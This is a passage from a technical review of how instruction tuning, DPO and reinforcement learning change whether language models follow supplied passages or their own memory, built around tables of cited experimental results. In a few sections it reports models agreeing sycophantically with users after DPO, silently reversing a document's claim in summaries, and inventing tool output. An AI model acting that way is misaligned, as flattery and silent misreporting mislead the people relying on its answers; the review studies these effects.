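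"Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory" describes tuning T5 and PaLM models on a mixture of relevant, counterfactual and irrelevant passages, and on questions with no passage. For an irrelevant passage, the target was whatever the base model had answered from memory, even if that was wrong. Using the correct answer as the target would have taught the model to ignore relevant passages too. The paper concludes that tuning on counterfactual passages alone, as Longpre and colleagues did, teaches a model to follow relevant passages but not to ignore irrelevant ones.

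Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that selective use can be hard to teach even when the training data include irrelevant premises. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts until the models could combine two stored facts to answer a new question. They then tuned the models on questions that began with a counterfactual premise. Equal numbers of examples had each of these forms:

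- The premise changes the first step: if Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
- The premise changes the second step: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- The premise is irrelevant: if New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The models first learned to repeat the name in the premise. This gives the right answer to the second kind of question ("Italy") but not to the others. They later learned to combine premises with stored facts, but they never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples were of that kind.

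Tuning can make a model forget earlier training, so Yamin and colleagues ran a control in which the model had to write out both steps of its reasoning from stored facts, with no premise. The model quickly reached 100% accuracy on new questions, so the difficulty came from the counterfactual task rather than from tuning itself or a new format. When the researchers instead included the counterfactual examples from the start of pretraining, accuracy on even the hardest kind of question approached 100%. Marking those examples with a special token, a method similar to the one Wang and colleagues used for context-dependent instructions, made learning faster.

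Tuning had mixed effects on large models. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B a premise, which was sometimes irrelevant, and asked whether one event causes another. They also tuned GPT-4o and Llama on only 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. Tuning made Llama worse at ignoring irrelevant premises, as it had with the small transformers, but it made GPT-4o better. GPT-5 ignored irrelevant premises almost perfectly without tuning.

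The larger models had more trouble with premises that contradicted what they knew. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and tuning GPT-4o helped only slightly. But some of these questions are debatable. For example, one premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The researchers suspect that commercial models' factuality training makes them favour memory, but they didn't test this.

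A test made only of relevant edits can't tell selective use from simple copying. The passage naming Perth as Australia's capital could come before three different questions:

| Question | Answers from memory | Copies the name in the passage | Uses the passage selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Perth | Perth |
| Which state or territory is Australia's capital in? | Australian Capital Territory | Perth | Western Australia |
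| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Perth | Ottawa |

An ordinary edited-passage test includes only the first question, so a model that copies and a model that reads selectively would both have a follow rate of 100%. The second question requires the model to combine the passage with something it remembers, and the third requires it to ignore the passage. The conflict test used by Lee and colleagues has only relevant passages, so copying could account for much of a score of 75.1.

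### How this fits with the late fall in reliance

Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance eventually fell even during training on SQuAD, where every example has a passage. Lee and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind used training data without supplied text, but a lack of supplied text can't explain the SQuAD result or the one from the Alpaca examples that include an input.

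The findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues, like Uzunoglu and colleagues, compare only finished models. Suppose Llama 2's conflict score rose from 50 to 85 and then fell to 75 during training with passages, and rose from 50 to 60 and then fell to 54 during training without them. Context reliance would have fallen late in both runs, but the model trained with passages would still have finished with a much higher score. Lee and colleagues don't give scores for the base models or intermediate steps, so their results don't show whether either kind of training lowered context reliance.

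Goyal and colleagues blame examples that the model can answer without the passage, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* recommends training on passages that contradict what the model remembers. On that account, false or unfamiliar facts should teach a model to rely on passages more than familiar ones do. A result from *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* fits this account less well. Llama 2's conflict score was 75.1 after training on passages with the original facts, 62.6 with false facts and 47.0 with new facts about artificial entities.

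Training on the false and new facts also lowered scores on ordinary questions. The model scored 72.1 on TriviaQA after training on the original facts, 59.1 after the false ones and 50.8 after the new ones. The synthetic examples may have been worse training data in general, which would hide any benefit from facts that the model couldn't recall. Separating the effect of data quality from the effect of unfamiliar facts would require original and synthetic passages of similar style and quality, and a test of how well the model knew each fact before training.

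## Base models compared with their released instruct versions

Pandere and colleagues compared the base models of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B with their released instruct versions. When the prompt stated a false claim in one short sentence, the base models gave the false answer 65% to 87% of the time, and the instruct models did so 22% to 37% of the time. When the prompt contained a longer passage arguing for the same claim, every model gave the false answer at least 88% of the time.

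The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models more sceptical of unsupported claims. But a model can complete their short prompt just by copying, so scepticism may not explain all of the gap between the base and instruct models.

### One false fact in two prompts

The facts come from ParaConflict, a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) used in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. Pandere's group kept only the facts whose true and false answers are each a single token, because their analysis of attention heads requires it. This left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. In each set, 532 prompts are about which sport an athlete plays.

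The filter doesn't check whether a model can recall the fact, so the prompts may include facts it can't recall. Both versions of a model received the same prompts, but tuning may have changed which facts the model could recall.

Here is the Canberra item in each form, with the long one slightly condensed:

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Short | The name of the capital city of Australia is Perth. The name of the capital city of Australia is |
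| Long | The name of the capital city of Australia is Perth. The government's official website lists it as the capital, and Perth has the royal palace and the seat of government. Question: What is the capital city of Australia? Answer: The capital city of Australia is |

The model continues the text for up to 10 tokens, and a program searches the continuation for the false answer and for any accepted form of the true one. The follow rates were:

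| Model | Short, base | Short, instruct | Long, base | Long, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The drops of 41 to 50 points on the short prompt are far too large to be chance. For Gemma, responses that gave neither of the two answers explain little of the drop. The base version had none and the instruct version had 48, but the update rate still falls from 0.87 to about 0.39 when those are excluded. Pandere and colleagues describe these 48 responses as abstentions, though their scorer would put a third answer such as "Sydney" in the same category.

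### The same heads before and after tuning

Tuning could lower the follow rate by making new attention heads important or by changing the influence of heads that already mattered. Pandere and colleagues call the first possibility rewiring and the second gating, and they argue for gating.

They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the balance between the passage's answer and the remembered one. On the short prompt, the base and instruct versions shared eight of their ten highest-scoring heads in Llama, and nine in Qwen and Gemma. Two random sets of ten heads would usually share none. On the long prompt, the two versions shared eight to ten.

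The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 most important connections in each version, the two versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. The researchers measured this only on the short prompt.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers also suppressed five context heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages. Follow rates fell sharply in the base models and less in the instruct models, but the instruct models started with lower rates, so the fourth column below divides each fall by the model's original follow rate.

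| Model | Original follow rate | Change with five context heads suppressed | Share of original rate lost | Average change with five random heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 46% | 0.00 |
| Llama, instruct | 0.263 | −0.10 | 38% | −0.01 |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | 64% | −0.03 |
| Qwen, instruct | 0.220 | −0.12 | 55% | +0.02 |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 95% | 0.00 |
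| Gemma, instruct | 0.369 | −0.34 | 92% | 0.00 |

Proportionally, the context heads matter almost as much after tuning as before. The random heads came from the same upper half of the network, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing just any five late heads. This is good evidence that when an instruct model does follow the passage, it uses much the same mechanism as its base model.

The evidence that a change in these heads caused the drop in the follow rate is weaker. On the scale from +1 (purely context) to −1 (purely memory), the average head's score changed by less than 0.05 in every model, and only two or three heads per model crossed zero. The scale measures the balance between a head's two effects, not their strength, so a context head could become much weaker without its score changing. But the weakening could also have happened elsewhere, for instance in the feed-forward layers.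 A more direct test would set the base model's context heads to the strengths found in the instruct model and check whether its follow rate drops to the instruct model's level.

The labels "context head" and "memory head" do not always describe what a head does. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* and warn that the heads they found may have other functions. Li, Chen and Tong ranked heads by their effect on passages with a swapped name, and found that two of the top four context heads had the opposite effect on coherent false passages.

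Which heads are involved can also depend on the kind of fact. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that make Llama 3.1 8B favour words from its prompt. They identified 36 of its 1,024 heads for questions about capital cities and 110 for questions about which company makes a product. About 70% of the Llama and Qwen prompts in the base-instruct comparison concern athletes, so the high overlap may hold mainly for sports.

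Pandere and colleagues expect that methods for switching off heads, developed on a base model, will also work on its instruct version. That seems reasonable for short prompts about similar facts. But if heads change roles between short and long passages, a method tuned on one length could backfire on the other, in either version of the model.

### Scepticism or less copying

The short prompt states the false sentence and then repeats it word for word, stopping just before the last word. Language models are very good at completing repeated text. Niu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model was given a string of random tokens followed by the start of the same string, and predicted the token that had come next the first time. A base model can complete the Perth prompt in the same way, without using any information about Australia from its training.

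Instruct models may also be more likely than base models to complete the repeated sentence as a correction, since someone who writes that the capital is Perth and immediately starts the same sentence again might be fixing a mistake. If so, the follow rate would drop on this prompt but not necessarily on ordinary passages.

Niu and colleagues also found a more general effect, which they call contextual entrainment. Any word in the prompt becomes more likely as the next word, even a single random word. They measured this with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Putting a random word before a question raised that word's logit by an average of 4.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.3 in its instruct version. An increase of 4 makes a word about 55 times as likely relative to words whose scores stay the same, but a random word usually starts out so unlikely that the model still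 doesn't answer with it.

Tuning doesn't seem to remove the tendency to favour words from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found much the same for whole sentences. Including a sentence in the prompt raised its average log-probability per token by 2.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.14 in the instruct version. If instruct models copy less in practice, something else may outweigh this tendency.

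Liu and Chu also ran an experiment that helps separate scepticism from copying. They asked models questions such as which country Tokyo is in, after either a false sentence about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France") or a true sentence about a different subject ("Paris is part of France"). The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No added sentence | False, same subject | True, different subject |
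|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0 | 29.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 80.8 | 69.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 79.2 | 55.3 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 80.8 | 64.6 | 81.4 |

An irrelevant true sentence about Paris lowered the base models' accuracy by 13 to 49 points, but lowered the instruct models' accuracy by at most 7. Tuning also reduced the harm from false sentences, but by a smaller proportion. In Llama, the loss fell from 57 points to 24 with a false sentence and from 35 to 6 with an irrelevant true one. Scepticism about false claims can't explain the improvement with true sentences, so at least part of the effect of tuning is to make models less easily distracted by nearby text, whether or not that text is false.

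Word-for-word copying can't explain the whole difference either, because these questions don't repeat the wording of the false sentence and the base models still lost much more accuracy than the instruct models. Because the change goes in the same direction in a different format, the result of Pandere and colleagues is more believable, even if their prompt inflates its size.

However, accuracy doesn't measure how often a model follows the added sentence, because wrong answers can have other causes. Base Gemma was less accurate after an irrelevant true sentence than after a relevant false one, which would be surprising if copying caused its errors. In a further test with true sentences, Liu and Chu switched off the attention heads most responsible for repeating the added sentence, choosing a separate set for each kind of fact. This removed about three-quarters of the boost to the sentence's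 probability in base Gemma, but accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 9.5%, compared with 10.4% when they switched off random heads instead. Base Gemma may have continued the text instead of answering the question, in which case its low accuracy doesn't show that it copied or trusted the added sentence.

The context heads in the base-instruct comparison may be mostly copying heads. If so, suppressing them would lower the follow rate whether the model was copying "Perth" or had accepted the claim, so the experiment on heads can't show which happened.

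Models can also become more resistant to false claims while becoming more prone to copying. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that the largest models in two older families were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Liu and Chu, however, found that larger models in newer families were slightly more inclined to repeat a false sentence, so the effect of size is unsettled. When a prompt allows both copying and accepting a false claim, the follow rate can't show which of the two tuning changed.

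The long prompt also changes several things at once. It adds supporting evidence, mentions the false answer three to five times, and ends with a question and the start of an answer. Any of these changes could explain the rise in Qwen's follow rate from 22% to 88%. The added evidence probably matters, since fluent false passages also persuaded chat models in earlier tests. But the question format may lead an instruct model to respond as it would to a reading exercise, where the right response is to answer from the text. Adding the question format to the short claim, and removing it from the long passage, would show how much of the effect comes from format.

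Pandere and colleagues used no chat template, so both versions of each model received exactly the same tokens. This makes the comparison cleaner, but people usually use instruct models with a template. Wang's group had found that template markers reduced some models' attention to the user's text. A template could therefore lower the follow rate further, or it could raise the rate by making clear that the user wants an answer based on the passage.

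The comparison also doesn't isolate supervised fine-tuning, because the drop on the short prompt reflects everything the developers did after pretraining.

### Answering from retrieved documents

An earlier comparison seemed to show that base models are better at using documents than their instruct versions. Cuconasu and colleagues tested both versions of four models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B) on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, a search program supplied one to ten unedited Wikipedia passages. The researchers prompted the models to extract the answer from the passages, or to write "NO-RES" if none contained it. The base models were about 20% more accurate on average.

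The base models' lead doesn't show that they relied more on the passages. On TriviaQA, the single best passage contained the answer for only 39.2% of questions, but the base version of Llama 2 answered 55.9% correctly when given that passage. It must have answered at least 16.7% of the questions from memory. Without a passage it scored 55.6%, so the passage raised its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

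Models that followed the instructions were at a disadvantage. With five passages, the answer was missing from the text for 49% of Natural Questions items and 37% of TriviaQA items. A model that followed the prompt and wrote "NO-RES" on these items got no credit, while one that ignored the instruction could score a point by recalling the answer. When the single passage lacked the answer on TriviaQA, the instruct version of Llama 2, prompted without a template, refused 30% of the time, while the base version seldom refused.

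Cuconasu and colleagues then removed the instruction to refuse. With five passages, the gap between Llama 2's base and instruct (without a template) versions shrank from 15.1 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 11.0 to 4.2 on Natural Questions. So the refusal instruction seems to account for at least half of that gap. They also report that instruct models did slightly better than base models in their earlier study, where the prompt always included a passage with the answer.

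In these tests, base models gave remembered answers more often than instruct models when the passages didn't contain the answer. Instruct models did so more often in the Perth test, where the passage contradicted the remembered answer. These results are compatible because the two situations call for different responses. The instruct models also seemed to know fewer answers. With no passages and no template, Llama 2's instruct version scored 37.3% on TriviaQA, about 18 points below the base version.

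### The chat template and the answer limit

Adding the recommended chat template often made the instruct models score much worse. With five passages, Llama 2's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 19.2% without the template to 0.5% with it. Cuconasu and colleagues found that, with the template, the models gave wordy answers when asked for short ones.

The program accepts the right answer anywhere in the response, so wordiness should lower these scores only if it pushes the answer past the length limit. The researchers stopped each response after 15 tokens on Natural Questions and 50 on TriviaQA. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up most of a 15-token limit.

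A later test allowed 200 tokens, which gives some indication of how much the limit mattered. The table shows accuracy with five passages.

| Model | Natural Questions, 15 tokens | Natural Questions, 200 tokens | TriviaQA, 50 tokens | TriviaQA, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 30.2% | 34.1% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2, instruct | 19.2% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 2, instruct with template | 0.5% | 8.5% | 18.1% | 14.9% |
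| Llama 3, base | 29.1% | 36.6% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 22.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3, instruct with template | 18.1% | 11.6% | 34.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, base | 27.7% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral, instruct | 31.7% | 33.6% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, instruct with template | 27.5% | 24.1% | 54.4% | 35.0% |

The 15-token limit probably lowered Llama 2's scores. Without a template, its instruct version nearly matched the base version on Natural Questions when it could generate more tokens. With the template and no passages, it scored 13.1% on the same dataset, so it could answer far more questions than its 0.5% score suggests.

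The token limit can't account for all of the low scores with a template. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 and Mistral did worse with the template when they had 200 tokens than when they had 15, and Mistral's TriviaQA score fell by 19 points. The longer test also changed the task by adding a worked example and asking for a supporting quotation from the passages. In one published response, Mistral with its template wrote "NO-RES" even though the answer was in a passage, which no token limit would explain. Rerunning the original prompts with only the limit changed would show how many correct answers the limit had cut off.

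## Context reliance after each training stage of open models

Some model families include a checkpoint from each training stage, which allows a finer comparison than base against instruct. Besides Tülu 3, these include OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, which also go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. If one of these models followed 80% of edited passages after SFT and 60% after DPO, the DPO stage must have caused the drop, because it was the only training between the two checkpoints.

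Which training stage has the largest effect depends on the test. SFT most improved OLMo 2's ability to find information in its prompt, while DPO caused the largest increase in Tülu 3's tendency to misreport documents that contradicted its training. RLVR had little effect on either.

### A stage changes the data as well as the objective

Each training stage uses different data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data for OLMo 2. The SFT stage of the 7B model used 939,344 prompts from 19 sources. The RLVR stage used training questions from two maths datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and some prompts from Tülu 3. A difference between the DPO and RLVR versions could therefore come from the reward or from the concentration on mathematics. Comparisons between model sizes have a similar problem, since the 1B and 32B models used a different SFT mix of 866,138 prompts.

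Training data can matter a lot even when the objective stays the same. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. In one part of the DPO data, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred responses and a very small one wrote the rejected ones. In another part, a GPT model judged the responses. Starting from the same SFT version, DPO on the first part alone produced more sycophantic agreement than DPO on the second alone.

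### Documents that contradict the model

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of training stages in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair share a template, but one makes a claim that models accept and the other makes a conflicting claim, so the first is a control for the second. The models summarised each document, and another language model judged whether the summary kept the claim. A summary that kept the claim counted as faithful even if it added a separate disclaimer.

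Their main measure is the difference between the two faithfulness rates. Llama 3.1 70B's instruct version was faithful to 95.7% of the documents it should agree with and 69.6% of the others, a gap of 26.1 percentage points. The gaps for Tülu 3 were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

OLMo 3 7B's gap also grew at the DPO stage, from 5.0 to 11.3 points. The comparison starts with the SFT versions, so it doesn't show whether the base models already had a gap.

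The problem was mostly with documents about health, science and social groups, where safety training is most likely to matter. The 70B model's faithfulness on these documents fell from 90.9% after SFT to 36.3% after DPO. The DPO version reported the opposite of the document's claim, with no indication of the change, in 46.9% of cases, compared with 6.2% for the SFT version. Hedged summaries remained rare.

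The effect on ordinary facts seems much smaller. Zahraei and colleagues also had the models answer a question from each document in one sentence, which is closer to the usual edited-passage test. Across 19 open model versions, the average gap was 30.6 points on safety documents, 9.5 on documents about facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjective topics, where models have no firm answer of their own. In a separate test of OLMo 3 7B, DPO clearly weakened the preference for faithful summaries of safety documents but hardly changed it for factual ones.

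This fits the high follow rates Pandere and colleagues found for instruct models on longer passages. A model may refuse to repeat a dangerous health claim but still follow a passage edited to name Perth as the capital of Australia.

Zahraei and colleagues ran the Tülu 3 SFT and DPO stages on Llama 3.1 8B themselves, with and without the safety data, to see what effect those data had.

| Training data | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
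|---|---|---|
| Full Tülu 3 data | 9.7 | 21.8 |
| Safety data removed | 8.7 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data made the DPO version 7.5 points more faithful on the safety documents, and the researchers conclude that these data are a primary cause of unfaithfulness there. But the overall gap shrank by less than two points, so most of it must have another cause. The researchers suggest that preference pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the rejected response. Their check of the Tülu 3 reward model complicates this explanation, because the model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of the safety pairs, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics.

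The best evidence that the preference data matter comes from another run, in which the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred responses, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap after DPO fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, only 1 point above the 9.7 measured after SFT.

This is also the closest available comparison of human feedback with SFT on edited passages, because the SFT and DPO versions share a base model and the documents contradict what the models learned in training. But DPO is not RLHF, and the earlier RLHF experiments used unedited text.

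### Which passages each stage favours

A model could follow the same number of edited passages after each training stage, but not the same ones. Wangsajaya and colleagues tested for this in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, and OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B. They used released versions of both OLMo models and of the 8B Llama, which was trained with the Tülu 3 data. They trained the 1B Llama themselves on the same SFT and DPO data as OLMo 2 1B.

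Two of the three test sets contain counterfactual passages, with 8,067 items from Xie and colleagues and 1,064 from Goyal and colleagues. The third, DRUID, has 5,490 real claims to check against evidence. For each passage, the researchers measured features such as its length, its fluency and how many words it shares with the question. They calculated how well each feature predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer.

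The AUROC score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage the model followed has a higher value of a given feature, such as length, than a randomly chosen one it didn't follow. A score of 0.5 means the feature doesn't help tell them apart. If a model follows only the 20 shortest of 100 passages, the score for length is 0. If it later follows the 80 shortest, the score is still 0, even though its follow rate has quadrupled. The score therefore can't show whether a training stage raised or lowered context reliance.

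SFT made all four models more likely, on all three datasets, to follow passages that were short, read fluently and shared words with the question. (The paper's abstract lists high length, but the results section reports a preference for shorter passages.) Swapping a name can make a passage less fluent, so SFT might also widen the difference between swapped and purpose-written passages, though the researchers didn't compare the two.

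DPO did not have a consistent effect. It returned the 1B Llama's preferences to roughly where they had been before SFT, but it strengthened the 8B Llama's preference for passages that share words with the question. The researchers attribute this to the preference data. They measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the preferred responses had more of it in both datasets:

| Model trained on the data | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Difference |
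|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.031 |

The difference has the same sign in both datasets, so the explanation works only if the size of the difference matters too. The models also differ in size and in their SFT data. Training the same SFT model separately on each preference dataset would be a better test. The link is also indirect, because the table describes responses in the training data, while the AUROC scores describe passages in the test prompts.

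In the released models, RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects. The researchers left RLVR out of their own training run because it would have taken about 344 hours, compared with 24 for SFT. They expected it to continue the trends from DPO because both methods penalise drift from the starting model. However, the direction of any change also depends on the reward.

In the paper's appendix, the 1B Llama's follow rate stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout SFT and DPO on both counterfactual datasets. One of these datasets came from Goyal and colleagues, but the 1B Llama did not show the large drop they had seen in Llama 2 7B.

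This doesn't rule out an early rise and fall, because Wangsajaya and colleagues saved the model only every 1,000 steps of SFT, whereas Goyal and colleagues tested theirs every 50. The prompt Wangsajaya and colleagues used also called the task a reading comprehension question, which probably encouraged the model to use the passage. And they tested every model on the same items, rather than only on those it could answer from memory, so a 1B model may often have had no remembered answer to give.

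### Finding information in the prompt

A model can also fail to give the passage's answer because it can't find that answer in the passage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this in OLMo 2 7B. They gave the model several pairs of words, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", followed by irrelevant words, then asked for the partner of one word. The pairs were random and changed in every trial, so the model had no remembered answer that conflicted with the prompt.

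The base model failed in 194 of 400 trials. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, so almost all the improvement came from SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's hidden states. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% in the base model to 95.3% after SFT and then levelled off. The base model answered only 51.5% of trials correctly, so its hidden states may already have contained some answers that it failed to give.

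If SFT has the same effect in other models, a lower follow rate after tuning probably does not mean that the model has become worse at finding the passage's answer. But most of the instruct models that Wang and colleagues tested were worse at retrieval than their base versions. The OLMo result comes from one model and a much simpler prompt, and it is hard to check independently because the public release lacks the raw trials.

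### Habits that survive later stages

The SFT data can leave habits that the later stages don't remove. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) followed three such habits through the released versions of Tülu 3 8B. The model gave short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, wrote code without an introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and solved maths problems in a particular style when the question had an elaborate framing. The researchers measured each habit by comparing the model's responses with and without the trigger in the prompt. DPO and RLVR strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

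Many of Tülu 3's maths training examples combine LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with solutions that use a Python package called sympy. The model can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the package's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions increased the model's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit of using sympy when a question contains LaTeX remained after RLVR on mathematics, even though that stage rewards correct answers.

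None of these tests used edited passages, but another habit learned in SFT could affect how models respond to them. About 250 SFT examples correct a false premise, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true premises of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A model with this habit might also dispute an edited passage, whether or not it remembers the right answer.

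The other habit is giving short answers when the prompt has a certain format. Tülu 3's data include extraction tasks with labels such as "Context:" and requests for short answers. When Murray and colleagues put logic questions into this format, the model used 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Many edited-passage tests use the same label, including the one by Wangsajaya and colleagues. If the label makes the model answer in one or two words, it could change the model's score without changing how much the model relies on the passage.

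### Reasoning models and altered problems

Reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models solve the problem in the prompt or a familiar one that resembles it. They altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 puzzles with a changed condition. One puzzle is Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile. The population never grows, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

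To distinguish misreading the condition from noticing it and then overriding it, the researchers scored only attempts whose opening paragraphs took the condition into account, according to a judge model. The table shows the percentage of these attempts that reached the right answer, for models that can run with long reasoning on or off.

| Model | Altered AIME maths, off | Altered AIME maths, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
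|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 | 33.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 | 24.1 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 | 50.5 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 65.9 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B detected the altered condition in the puzzles more often (96% of attempts, compared with 84% with reasoning off), but it then got far more of them wrong. Similarly, Zahraei and colleagues found that having Llama 3.1 70B reason before summarising widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

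Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original ones from 75.4% to 31.1%. But when OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned for longer, its score on altered problems from MATH500, another maths dataset, rose from 39.1% to 53.5%.

These comparisons don't isolate reinforcement learning. Each row of the table compares one model in two modes, so it shows the effect of writing out the reasoning, not of the training that taught the model to do so. Other pairs in the study, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, have different weights, but they differ in more than reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which part of the training is responsible.

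The study also compared models trained with different rewards. On the altered AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.0% and Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with a simple reward for correct answers, scored 47.5%. The study describes Open-Reasoner-Zero as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the title of Open-Reasoner-Zero's paper refers to reinforcement learning "on the base model". If the title is right, the two models share only a base, and the instruct model's tuning could explain part of the difference. Eurus-PRIME, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 59.2%, and its difference from the instruct model is well within the margin of error.

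The released DPO and RLVR versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 allow a cleaner comparison because each RLVR model was trained from the DPO version. Neither faithfulness to documents nor retrieval changed much between the two versions. But the RLVR rewards did little to encourage a change in how the models treat a passage that contradicts their memory. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, researchers have to train one starting model in several ways, as Gupta and Gupta did.

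Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a version of OLMo 3 7B at several points during 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding problems, with no other training in between. Its accuracy at recalling one of ten word pairs fell from 59% to 51%. Each point had 300 trials, so some of the drop could be chance. The word pairs again didn't conflict with anything the model had learned.

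## Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning from one starting model

Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct in nine ways and tested each version on the same 1,089 items. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model followed false statements about as often as before. Supervised tuning on conflicting passages raised the rate modestly, and DPO raised it most. This doesn't show that DPO is the best algorithm for the purpose, because its training pairs directly favored the passage's answer over the remembered one, while four of the five GRPO rewards did not.

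### Nine recipes

The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further training on an instruct model. The table lists each recipe's update rate. Gupta and Gupta repeated six of the recipes with four random seeds each.

| Recipe | What earns credit in training | Update rate, one run | Average gain, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.558 | – |
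| GRPO, answers | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.569 | 0.006 |
| GRPO, evidence prompt | The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 0.595 | 0.017 |
| GRPO, citations | The right answer, plus citing the right passages | 0.563 | – |
| GRPO, passage benefit | The right answer, plus an answer that the passage makes more probable | 0.577 | – |
| GRPO, edited passages | The edited passage's answer | 0.566 | – |
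| SFT, control | Example answers, no conflicts | 0.583 | about 0.019 |
| SFT, mixed | Example answers for conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 0.602 | 0.047 |
| SFT, conflict | Example answers, 78% of them for conflicting passages | 0.620 | 0.063 |
| DPO | The passage's answer over the remembered one | 0.646 | 0.092 |

The first four GRPO recipes used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from several passages. The passages are unedited, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model recalled it or read it in the passages.

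The passage-benefit reward comes closest to addressing this. It adds the quantity

log p(answer | question, passage) − log p(answer | question)

If the passage raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.8 to 0.9, the natural log of that probability rises by only about 0.12. If it raises the probability of an unfamiliar mayor's name from 0.01 to 0.9, the increase is 4.5. But GRPO compares responses to the same question, and on unedited passages the remembered answer and the passage's answer are the same, so the reward can't train the model to choose between them.

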